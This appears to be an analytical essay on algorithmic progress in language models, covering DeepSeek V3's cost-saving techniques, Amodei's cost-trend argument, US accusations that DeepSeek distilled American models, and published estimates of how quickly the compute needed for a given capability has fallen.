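Context length stopped being an obstacle in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 in versions that could handle about 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The larger limit is almost exactly the one R1-Zero started training with. Two months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* showed that a model based on GPT-4 could correctly solve at least 78% of a sample of MATH problems, given many attempts. If GPT-4 did not tend to check its work, training it on a few thousand examples written by people might have taught it to. The reinforcement learning would have taken little compute compared with training GPT-4.

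Reinforcement learning for reasoning could therefore have first produced a clear and convincing gain in competition mathematics sometime between early 2023 and August 2024. The early date assumes that GPT-4 was good enough, perhaps with some human-written examples to start it off. The later date is the release of Qwen2-Math-7B, on which DeepSeek showed that the method works. The middle of 2023 seems the best single guess, but only for OpenAI and perhaps Google, because the public models of that year were much weaker. A score like o1's 79.2% on the AIME probably needed a better base model than anyone had in 2023.

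Part of the time before o1's release was also ordinary development. Ashvin Nair, who worked on o1, said in a late 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast, *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*, that about a dozen people began the work, encouraged by small prototypes that were surprisingly accurate at mathematical reasoning. Reuters reported in November 2023 that an OpenAI project called Q* could solve school-level mathematics problems, and later reporting linked that project to o1. If that link is correct, OpenAI found the method within months of the earliest plausible date. The release came at most about 18 months after that date, and competitors with comparable base models neglected the idea for no longer than that.

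## DeepSeek's cost reductions and whether they were a break from the trend

R1 inherited most of its knowledge from its base model, V3, which had attracted attention for its low training cost. DeepSeek put that cost at $5.576 million when it released V3 in late December 2024. Investors took little notice until DeepSeek released R1 on January 20 and its chatbot reached the top of Apple's US download chart. On January 27, shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell by about 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, a record for one day.

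Investors seem to have concluded that developers would soon need far fewer chips. That would be plausible if DeepSeek had found large savings that everyone else had missed. But the cost figures had been public for a month before the crash, so its timing shows when investors noticed V3, not when training became cheaper.

### What the $5.6 million covered

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China, with slower connections between chips to comply with US export rules. Pre-training the base model took 2.664 million of those hours, or just under two months on 2,048 chips. Extending the model to long texts took 119,000 hours, and turning it into a chatbot took 5,000. Guo and colleagues later reported another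 147,000 hours, or $294,000, for R1, excluding the cost of V3 itself.

Both figures cover only the final training runs. They exclude earlier research and experiments, salaries, and the cost of collecting data. The compute used for some of the experiments can be estimated. DeepSeek tested three of its new techniques by training pairs of smaller models, one with the technique and one without, on 540 billion to 1.33 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, these tests alone used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a fifth as much as V3's own pre-training.

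The company also had to own the chips. Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion. At that price, the 2,048 chips used to train V3 would have cost about $40 million. Amodei heads Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. He objected to comparing DeepSeek's $6 million, which paid for one training run, with the billions that American companies spend on their entire operations. He put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's".

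### Where the savings came from

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary Transformer, every token passes through all of each layer's parameters. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced the largest part of the layer with 257 small networks, called experts. One expert processes every token. A router scores the other 256 for each token and sends the token to the eight that score highest. Each token therefore uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, and training compute depends on the 37 billion.

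Routers tend to overuse a few experts and leave the rest idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias that affects only which eight experts the router picks. After every update, the bias falls by 0.001 for overloaded experts and rises by 0.001 for underused ones. In a test with a 229-billion-parameter model, replacing the penalty with this bias raised the score on GSM8K's school math problems from 70.7% to 74.5%, though the score on MMLU's exam questions fell from 68.3% to 67.2%.

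Mixtures of experts date from 1991. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google used them in very large language models in 2017, and Google built Transformer versions from 2020. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), the French company Mistral released a popular open model of this kind, Mixtral, in late 2023, with 13 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters active. Mixtral picks two of eight experts in each layer, which allows 28 combinations. V3 picks eight of 256, which allows about 400 trillion, so its experts can specialize much more narrowly. V3 came about seven years after the first large demonstration of the basic idea, but less than a year after DeepSeek published the version with many small experts in January 2024.

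The second technique, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. When a Transformer generates text, each new token draws on stored lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. In the standard design, each of V3's 128 attention heads would store a key and a value of 128 numbers each, or 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 instead stores 512 numbers, from which fixed matrices can rebuild all the keys and values, and another 64 that encode position. For a text of 128,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, this cuts the memory from about 510 gigabytes to 9. But the usual baseline in 2024 already needed less memory than the standard design. In Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, groups of heads share keys and values, so the model stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, about 3.6 times as many as V3.

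DeepSeek introduced latent attention in V2, in May 2024. The memory problem it addresses is as old as the Transformer, and Shazeer proposed sharing keys and values in 2019, so someone could probably have found the compressed version around then. It would have been of little use at the time, because models handled only a few thousand tokens. Latent attention also did little to lower the $5.6 million training cost, since it mainly makes a finished model cheaper to run.

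Third, DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed. An 8-bit format can represent only 256 values. Programs normally rescale a whole table of numbers so that the largest just fits, but then one extreme entry can leave only a few values near zero to represent all the others. DeepSeek rescaled each group of 128 numbers separately, so an extreme entry affected only its own group. The chips also rounded too heavily when adding up products, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so the program moved the running total to more precise hardware after every 128 products. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

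Researchers had trained small networks with 8-bit numbers by 2018, but Nvidia's chips could not multiply such numbers at double speed until the generation released in 2022. DeepSeek's V3 therefore came about two years after the speedup became available, and other groups published partial successes in that time. DeepSeek described V3 as the first demonstration of 8-bit training on an extremely large model.

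Multi-token prediction, the fourth technique, trains the model to predict the token after next as well as the next one, which gives it more to learn from the same text. In DeepSeek's test on the 229-billion-parameter model, the technique raised the share of HumanEval programming problems solved from 44.5% to 53.7%. Most other scores rose by less than two points, and the model predicted ordinary text no better. Researchers had tried predicting several tokens ahead in 2020, and a group at Meta showed benefits for large language models in April 2024, eight months before V3.

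The last saving came from scheduling. The experts are spread across many chips, so tokens have to travel between them, and on the H800's slow connections this took about as long as the computation. DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, has each chip compute for one batch of text while it sends and receives data for another. DeepSeek also limited each token to at most four of the eight-chip machines and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle the traffic.

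DualPipe also reduces the time chips spend waiting for one another, but most of that gain was already available from earlier schedules. DeepSeek published formulas for this idle time. With 16 stages and a backward pass that takes twice as long as a forward pass, they give 45 units of waiting for a standard schedule from 2018, 15 for one from 2023, and 14 for DualPipe if overlapping brings no further speedup. Sending data through a pipeline from both ends was also known by 2021. DualPipe's new feature was hiding the traffic between experts, which few developers needed until they trained large mixtures of experts.

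DeepSeek's published running times for three of its models, all on H800s, show how these techniques combine. The last column gives the operations each chip performed per second, again counting six FLOP per active parameter per token.

| Model | Active parameters | Chip hours per trillion tokens | FLOP per chip per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B (2023), no experts | 67 billion | 300,600 | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ |
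| DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) | 21 billion | 172,800 | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 180,000 | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ |

V2 needed less than a third of the older model's operations per token, but each chip worked at little more than half the speed, so chip time per token fell by only 43%. V3's chips ran 1.7 times as fast as V2's, mostly because of 8-bit arithmetic and better scheduling. These changes mainly recovered the speed lost in the switch to a mixture-of-experts design.

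### V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

V3's pre-training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has no experts, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the same formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11.5 times as much. Meta reported 30.84 million H100 hours for that model, which works out to the same number of operations per chip-hour as V3. V3 therefore used less chip time entirely because it needed fewer operations.

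DeepSeek tested both base models and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B under the same conditions. Qwen2.5 72B, another model without a mixture-of-experts design, was trained on about 18 trillion tokens.

| | V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 87.1% | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 61.6% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
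| HumanEval (programming) | 65.2% | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 82.9% | 71.9% | 82.7% |
| Bits per byte on ordinary text (lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.638 | 0.542 |

V3 scored better than Llama with an elevenfold saving, but Qwen2.5 makes this less clearly a break from the trend. Qwen2.5 had an ordinary design and came out three months earlier, and it also beat Llama at exam questions and mathematics, with about a fifth of the compute. Its weak results on general knowledge and ordinary text suggest that its training data leaned towards exams and mathematics. DeepSeek had also increased the share of mathematics and programming in V3's data, so some of V3's lead in those subjects probably reflects its data.

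The bottom row is less sensitive to that choice. V3 was slightly worse than Llama at predicting ordinary text, but it used less than a tenth of the compute. This large saving must come mostly from the experts, because V3's other techniques barely changed the number of operations or the loss.

Meta knew about mixtures of experts when it built Llama 3.1, but chose a simpler design because it was more likely to train stably. It switched to mixtures of experts in its next generation, in April 2025. Llama 3.1 is therefore a documented case of a company with plenty of chips not using a large, published efficiency gain. Closed companies may have chosen differently. Leaks in 2023 described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

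### Did scarcity expose neglected savings?

Two days after the crash, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls may have been speeding up China's progress by pushing engineers there to use limited computing resources more efficiently. If so, companies with more chips had been ignoring savings they could have achieved with some engineering effort, as one would expect if there were a large overhang.

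The scheduling work fits this explanation best. DeepSeek had to work around connections that were slow because of the export rules, and a company with H100s had less reason to do so. The other techniques would have saved money for anyone. Amodei rejected the argument altogether. He estimated that the large American companies had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, so DeepSeek was not much more constrained than they were. He did credit DeepSeek with real innovations in compressing keys and values and in pushing mixtures of experts further than before.

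The ages of the ideas suggest modest neglect. Four of the five techniques had existed in a form close to DeepSeek's for between eight months and about five years before DeepSeek used them, and the oldest of the four had little value for most of that time. Only the mixture of experts had been known to work in large language models for much longer, and it needed the scheduling work to deliver its full benefit on DeepSeek's chips.

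### Amodei's on-trend argument

Amodei argued that V3 was an expected point on a cost curve that had been falling for years. In his account, every leading company regularly finds improvements, which he called "compute multipliers". Many improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.2, some by about 2, and a few by about 10. He guessed that together they lowered costs about fourfold a year.

1. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, so a model of equal quality should by then cost a third to a quarter as much.
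2. V3 was worse than Sonnet, by an amount worth about a factor of two in training cost.
3. A model like V3 should therefore cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet.
4. V3 cost about $6 million and Sonnet a few tens of millions, so V3 was on trend at best.

V3 was 5 times cheaper than Sonnet if Sonnet cost $30 million, and 9 times cheaper if it cost $50 million. Both ratios are close to the predicted eight. But this conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold rate, which was a guess. Amodei also cites a measured rate of 1.68 a year from a 2020 paper by his former team at OpenAI. At that rate the expected ratio is 3.4, and V3 would have been well ahead of the trend. Amodei also had an interest in the answer, since he was defending his company's spending and the export controls.

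Even so, the argument is more convincing than a comparison with Llama because it starts from one of the best models of the time. DeepSeek's progress also looks gradual. V2 already had latent attention and many small experts, and V3 added the rest seven months later.

If Amodei is right, V3 is not evidence that researchers suddenly found a large backlog of ideas. A steady fourfold yearly decline in cost would still depend on undiscovered improvements, because researchers have to find new ones every year to sustain it. For example, a year's decline could come from one idea that cuts cost by a factor of 2 and four that each cut it by a factor of 1.2, which multiply to about 4.1 if their gains don't overlap. The trend shows how fast researchers find such ideas, but we can't tell from it how many remain.

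Amodei also thought the market had drawn the wrong conclusion. When training becomes more efficient, he wrote, companies use the savings to train better models, and total spending keeps rising. He has been right so far, as the companies that build the largest AI systems spent far more on chips in 2026 than in 2024.

### Did DeepSeek borrow from stronger models?

Another explanation is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If V3 learned from GPT-4o's answers, OpenAI had already paid for part of V3's training. The saving would then have depended on a stronger model that wasn't available earlier, so it would be weak evidence of ideas that anyone could have used sooner.

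In September 2026 the US government detailed this accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek and five other companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and wrote that DeepSeek had used such data to train V3 and R1. They called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of that data.

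The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the charges unfounded and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to Chan (2026) in the Associated Press report *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Chan's request for comment. China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times.

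Most of the 12 American models that the agencies list as sources, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions, such as the March 2025 update to V3. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came out early enough to have contributed to the original V3 and R1, but Guo and colleagues describe the presence of OpenAI models' answers in V3's web data as incidental.

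Even 10 billion tokens of distilled text would be less than 0.1% of V3's 14.8 trillion, so distillation cannot explain why pre-training was cheap. The mixture-of-experts design and efficient use of chips explain the low cost per token, whatever the text contained. But a small amount of good data can greatly improve the later stages of training. For example, 800,000 examples from R1 taught much smaller models to reason at length, and DeepSeek also trained V3 on answers from an internal version of R1. Distillation from American models could therefore account for some of the chatbot's high scores, but it would explain little of the base model's efficiency.

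### From V3 to V4

DeepSeek kept lowering costs with its next models, mainly for long texts. V3.2, released in late 2025, was the same size as V3 but used sparse attention, in which each new token draws on a selection of earlier tokens instead of all of them. V4, released as a preview in April 2026, also merges the stored keys and values of neighboring tokens before selecting among them. Some of its layers instead merge far more tokens at a time and use all the merged entries.

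According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the preview included two models: V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. With a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of V3.2's memory for keys and values. V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's computation and 7% of its memory.

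| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 400 |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2,460 |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 670 |

In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4-Flash beat that of V3.2 on most benchmarks. V3.2 had at least as much training as V3, so 16 months after V3, DeepSeek could surpass its level with about three quarters of the compute used for V3, a gain in compute efficiency of at least 1.3 times. The true gain may be much higher, because V4-Flash did better than V3.2 and DeepSeek kept it small to make it cheap to run. With V4-Pro, DeepSeek did what Amodei had predicted and used three times as much compute as for V3 to get a better model. DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro's reasoning trailed that of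 the best American models by three to six months.

### Lower prices and cheaper training

Prices for using these models also fell, though not steadily. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens for V3. ChangeRadar's price-tracking page *DeepSeek* listed V4-Flash at $0.14 and $0.28 in late August 2026. But by then DeepSeek was raising prices. It had planned to double them at busy hours, according to DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026), and in August it announced increases for V4, which Moon (2026) reported under the headline *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*.

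A newer and larger model, V4.1-Flash, followed in September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it cost $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output during quiet hours, and twice that during busy ones. The busy-hour price was slightly higher than V3's in early 2025, but the model was much more capable. Recently processed input cost only $0.003 during quiet hours, which lowered the cost of running AI agents that reread the same files many times.

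Prices can also change overnight without any change in a model's efficiency. On OpenRouter, several companies sell access to the same models. Between December 3 and 4, 2026, the input price there fell from $0.13 to $0.045 per million tokens for V4-Flash and rose from $0.59 to $0.89 for V4-Pro, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026).

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate technical progress from such effects. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest available price to get the cost of the whole test, since a reasoning model can be cheap per token but use many more tokens. They estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025, among models that offered the best value when they were released.

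The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold on AIME-style mathematics. To reduce the effect of shrinking profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models with public weights, which any company can host and sell. Among these models, the cost fell 4.6-fold and 4.7-fold a year. Hardware costs fell about 30% a year, and adjusting for this left declines of 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold. They attribute this threefold yearly gain to algorithms, in a broad sense that includes better data and distillation.

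The estimate is less certain than the close agreement suggests. The 90% range for the science questions runs from 1.5 to 6.8. When the researchers included all models with public weights, not just those offering the best value, the cost on that test did not measurably fall. The rate of decline also varied with quality, from 1.7-fold a year for the weakest models to 31-fold for the strongest. The cost of running whichever model had the top score rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and wrote longer answers.

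A threefold yearly fall in running costs does not imply a threefold fall in training compute, because many developers use extra training compute to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. V4-Flash is an extreme example, trained on six times as many tokens per active parameter as V3. It uses about a third as many operations as V3 to process a token in a short text, but training it took three quarters as much compute.

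## How much algorithms have improved and where the gains came from

To measure progress across the whole field, researchers usually fix a level of performance and estimate how much less training compute developers need each year to reach it. Their estimates range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year. They also disagree about whether the gains came from many small inventions, from one or two large ones, or from better training data.

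### The main estimates

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to train newer designs to the accuracy of an older one and compare the compute used. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI re-implemented public designs that came after Krizhevsky's network, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012. They found that by 2019, matching its accuracy took 44 times less compute. That is an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year, the measured rate that Amodei cited in his essay on DeepSeek.

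Retraining hundreds of language models would cost too much, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used published results instead. They collected the losses of about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard sets of text. They then fitted a scaling law in which better methods act like extra parameters and extra data:

L = A/(N·eⁿᵗ)^α + B/(D·eᵈᵗ)^β

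Here t is the time in years, and n and d are the rates at which parameters and data become more effective. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate n + d. The best fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of a little less than threefold a year and about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted a measure that covers more than predicting text. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, and assumed that

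capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods. Models of different sizes within one family, such as Meta's Llama 2, share the same methods, so comparing them gives k. The average over three Llama families was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wanted the same rise from compute alone would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much.

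Aaron Scher's estimates from December 2025 are higher still. He picked a capability level that a leading model had reached and measured how much less compute was needed to match it each year. His central estimates range from a 16-fold to a 60-fold reduction a year.

| Estimate | Subject | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | – |
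| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language model loss, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | General benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Catching up with an earlier leader | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |

The range for the 2024 study comes from a later recalculation with updated data. Scher's range is an 80% interval around his overall guess of 20.

### Why the estimates are so uncertain

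The sixfold figure depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only twelve models. Using each of the three Llama families separately gives estimates of 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold a year, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different.

Catch-up estimates are even more fragile because each rests on a few models. At one capability level, the method gave a 30,000-fold fall in required compute per year. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year. But the two companies were using different methods at the same time, so the gap doesn't measure a month of progress. Catch-up rates should also exceed the rate at which leaders improve, because a company that is catching up can copy published techniques or train on the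 answers of a leader's model.

The 2024 study also overlooks differences between companies, because its formula assumes that every developer has the same methods on any given date. Parker Whitfill pointed out that the developers with the best methods may also have used the most compute, which would keep the statistics from properly separating the effects of the two. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a February 2026 article for Epoch AI, since the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

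These figures all measure improvements in reinforcement learning and other later training poorly, because few developers publish how much compute they spend on it. Benchmark scores can also rise because developers train for the benchmarks. Ho's best guess for all kinds of training was a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times, though he said his guess might change from day to day.

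Although the ranges are wide, progress is unlikely to have been negligible. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far better on the MMLU exam questions. Ho converts this gain to a twofold to fivefold algorithmic improvement per year.

### Anthropic's account of its own models

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that were the best available.

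Anthropic said only that most of its 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and a commenter on backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Anthropic may also be unusual, since its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

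Kaplan's data also suggest that much of the progress came after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. An estimate based only on pretraining loss would miss these gains.

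Pretraining loss has also started falling faster, at least at OpenAI. The company published the losses of 13 of its base models on text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The acceleration is hard to interpret as algorithmic progress, because larger training runs and training on more code also lower the loss.

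### Taking the Transformer apart

A total such as 22,000 does not show which inventions produced it. Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild the total from its parts in a study that first appeared in November 2025. They trained a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

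| Modern choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing the input of each block | Normalizing its output | 1.87 |
| AdamW update rule | Plain SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |

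These gains overlap. When the researchers reverted four components at once to approximate the 2017 Transformer, they expected a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, the product of the individual losses, but measured only 1.33-fold. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in the original Model T because the other parts no longer suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much better the new engine is. The size of the overlap depends on the measurement, though. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to many runs, while comparing individual runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55.

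Most of the 22,000-fold gain remains unexplained at this scale, even under generous assumptions. All the changes from the LSTM to the modern Transformer together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Published estimates suggest another factor of 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These four factors multiply to about 76.

The researchers therefore tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, and fitted the curve A·C^−α to the part of the loss above an estimated floor of 1.9. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017 Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Switching from the LSTM to the 2017 Transformer therefore raised the exponent by about a third, and adding the modern components raised it by only about another 4%.

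To turn the slopes into a gain, set the two losses equal. If a Transformer uses compute C, the LSTM needs compute C′ such that

A_L·C′^−α_L = A_T·C^−α_T

which gives

C′/C = (A_L/A_T)^(1/α_L) × C^(α_T/α_L − 1)

The exponents for the LSTM and the 2017 Transformer imply that the Transformer's advantage grows as compute to the power of about 0.33, so it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

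Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and added the gain from correcting the balance between model size and training data. Because the gains multiply, they used logarithms to work out each one's share of the total.

| Source of the gain | Factor in 2023 | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
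| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the total. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which could come from data, small untested inventions, or errors in either estimate.

### How one discovery can look like steady progress

The Transformer appeared in 2017, but its advantage grows with the size of training runs, so it continues to add to measured progress as long as those runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the compute used to train notable models rose 4.1-fold a year. The table uses their estimates of the Transformer's advantage in 2017 and 2023, which assume a well-chosen balance of model size and training data, and fills in the years between at a constant rate.

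| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM | Gain over the 2017 Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 77 | 1 |
| 2019 | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 200 | 1 |
| 2021 | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 510 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1.3 × 10²² | 1,300 | 1 |

In this example, algorithms improved 1.6-fold a year for six years relative to the LSTM, even though nobody invented anything after 2017. A statistical study that relates performance to dates would attribute the trend to a series of new ideas, and published data can't easily rule out this mistake. Ho and colleagues also tried versions of their 2024 formula in which the exponents differed or changed over time, and some fitted almost as well as the version they chose.

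The distortion is much smaller when a developer compares each model with the one before. Davidson gives an invented example in which a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, a 3.3-fold gain. If the company instead used the new methods to train a model at the 2025 scale, the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, a 2.5-fold gain. The difference comes from the larger training run. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress in roughly the first way, so their figures would somewhat overstate what automated researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

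Larger training runs also explain little of Anthropic's recent algorithmic progress. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million to train at $2 per chip-hour, and the chips ran as fast as DeepSeek's, its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2026 model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP would have used about five times as much. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, but a fivefold increase raises it by a factor of only 1.7. Most of Anthropic's algorithmic gains since 2024 must then have come from something newer, whether reinforcement learning, data or secret inventions.

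### The limits of small experiments

The LSTM and Transformer curves come from about three days of work on eight GPUs. Extending them to 2023 requires extrapolating across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute, so small errors in slope produce large errors in the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

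The study's figures also changed between versions. The version Ho discussed in February 2026 gave a gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, while the revised slopes imply about 6,600-fold at the same scale.

There may also be a better way to train large LSTMs that nobody has found. Researchers spent years learning to scale Transformers and stopped working on LSTMs at about the same time, so LSTMs may look worse than they are. On the other hand, the networks in these experiments processed only 128 tokens at a time. A Transformer can access every earlier token directly, while an LSTM must compress them into a fixed-size memory, so longer texts would probably have widened the gap.

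The study's exact total is therefore not very reliable. Its evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute is stronger, because the trend appears within the measured range and an earlier comparison on speech data found the same pattern.

### Better data as the main cause

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the progress came from training data. Early language models learned from raw web pages. Developers now filter and rewrite that text, choose the mixture of subjects, and add text that other models wrote for training. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which sells training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han took a similar position in a September 2026 article, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

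In his Epoch AI article, Ho finds this account plausible. He compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two networks look fairly similar. Training on another model's output can greatly reduce the compute needed. DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, learned from the larger BERT and kept 97% of its performance with 3% as much training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT.

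Direct comparisons of datasets have found smaller effects. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study in which the best new collection of web text gave a tenfold gain in efficiency, while most older collections were within a factor of three of one another. Some estimates also show rapid progress after leaving out models that learned from other models. If such learning were the main cause, leaving those models out should have removed much of the measured progress. Ho concludes that neither data nor scale fully accounts for the measured rates of progress. He thinks data better explains the period just before he wrote, when capabilities rose without much growth in training compute.

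Data also makes "progress" harder to define, because exam-style training text can raise exam scores without making a model more capable in general.

### GPT-2 for $73 and Deep Blue's chess on a 1994 computer

A fixed goal avoids some of these problems, because anyone can check whether a new method reaches it. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy reported that nanochat, his open-source program for training small chatbots, could train a model that matches GPT-2 for about $73. He estimated that training the original in 2019 cost about $43,000. That is about a 600-fold reduction in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

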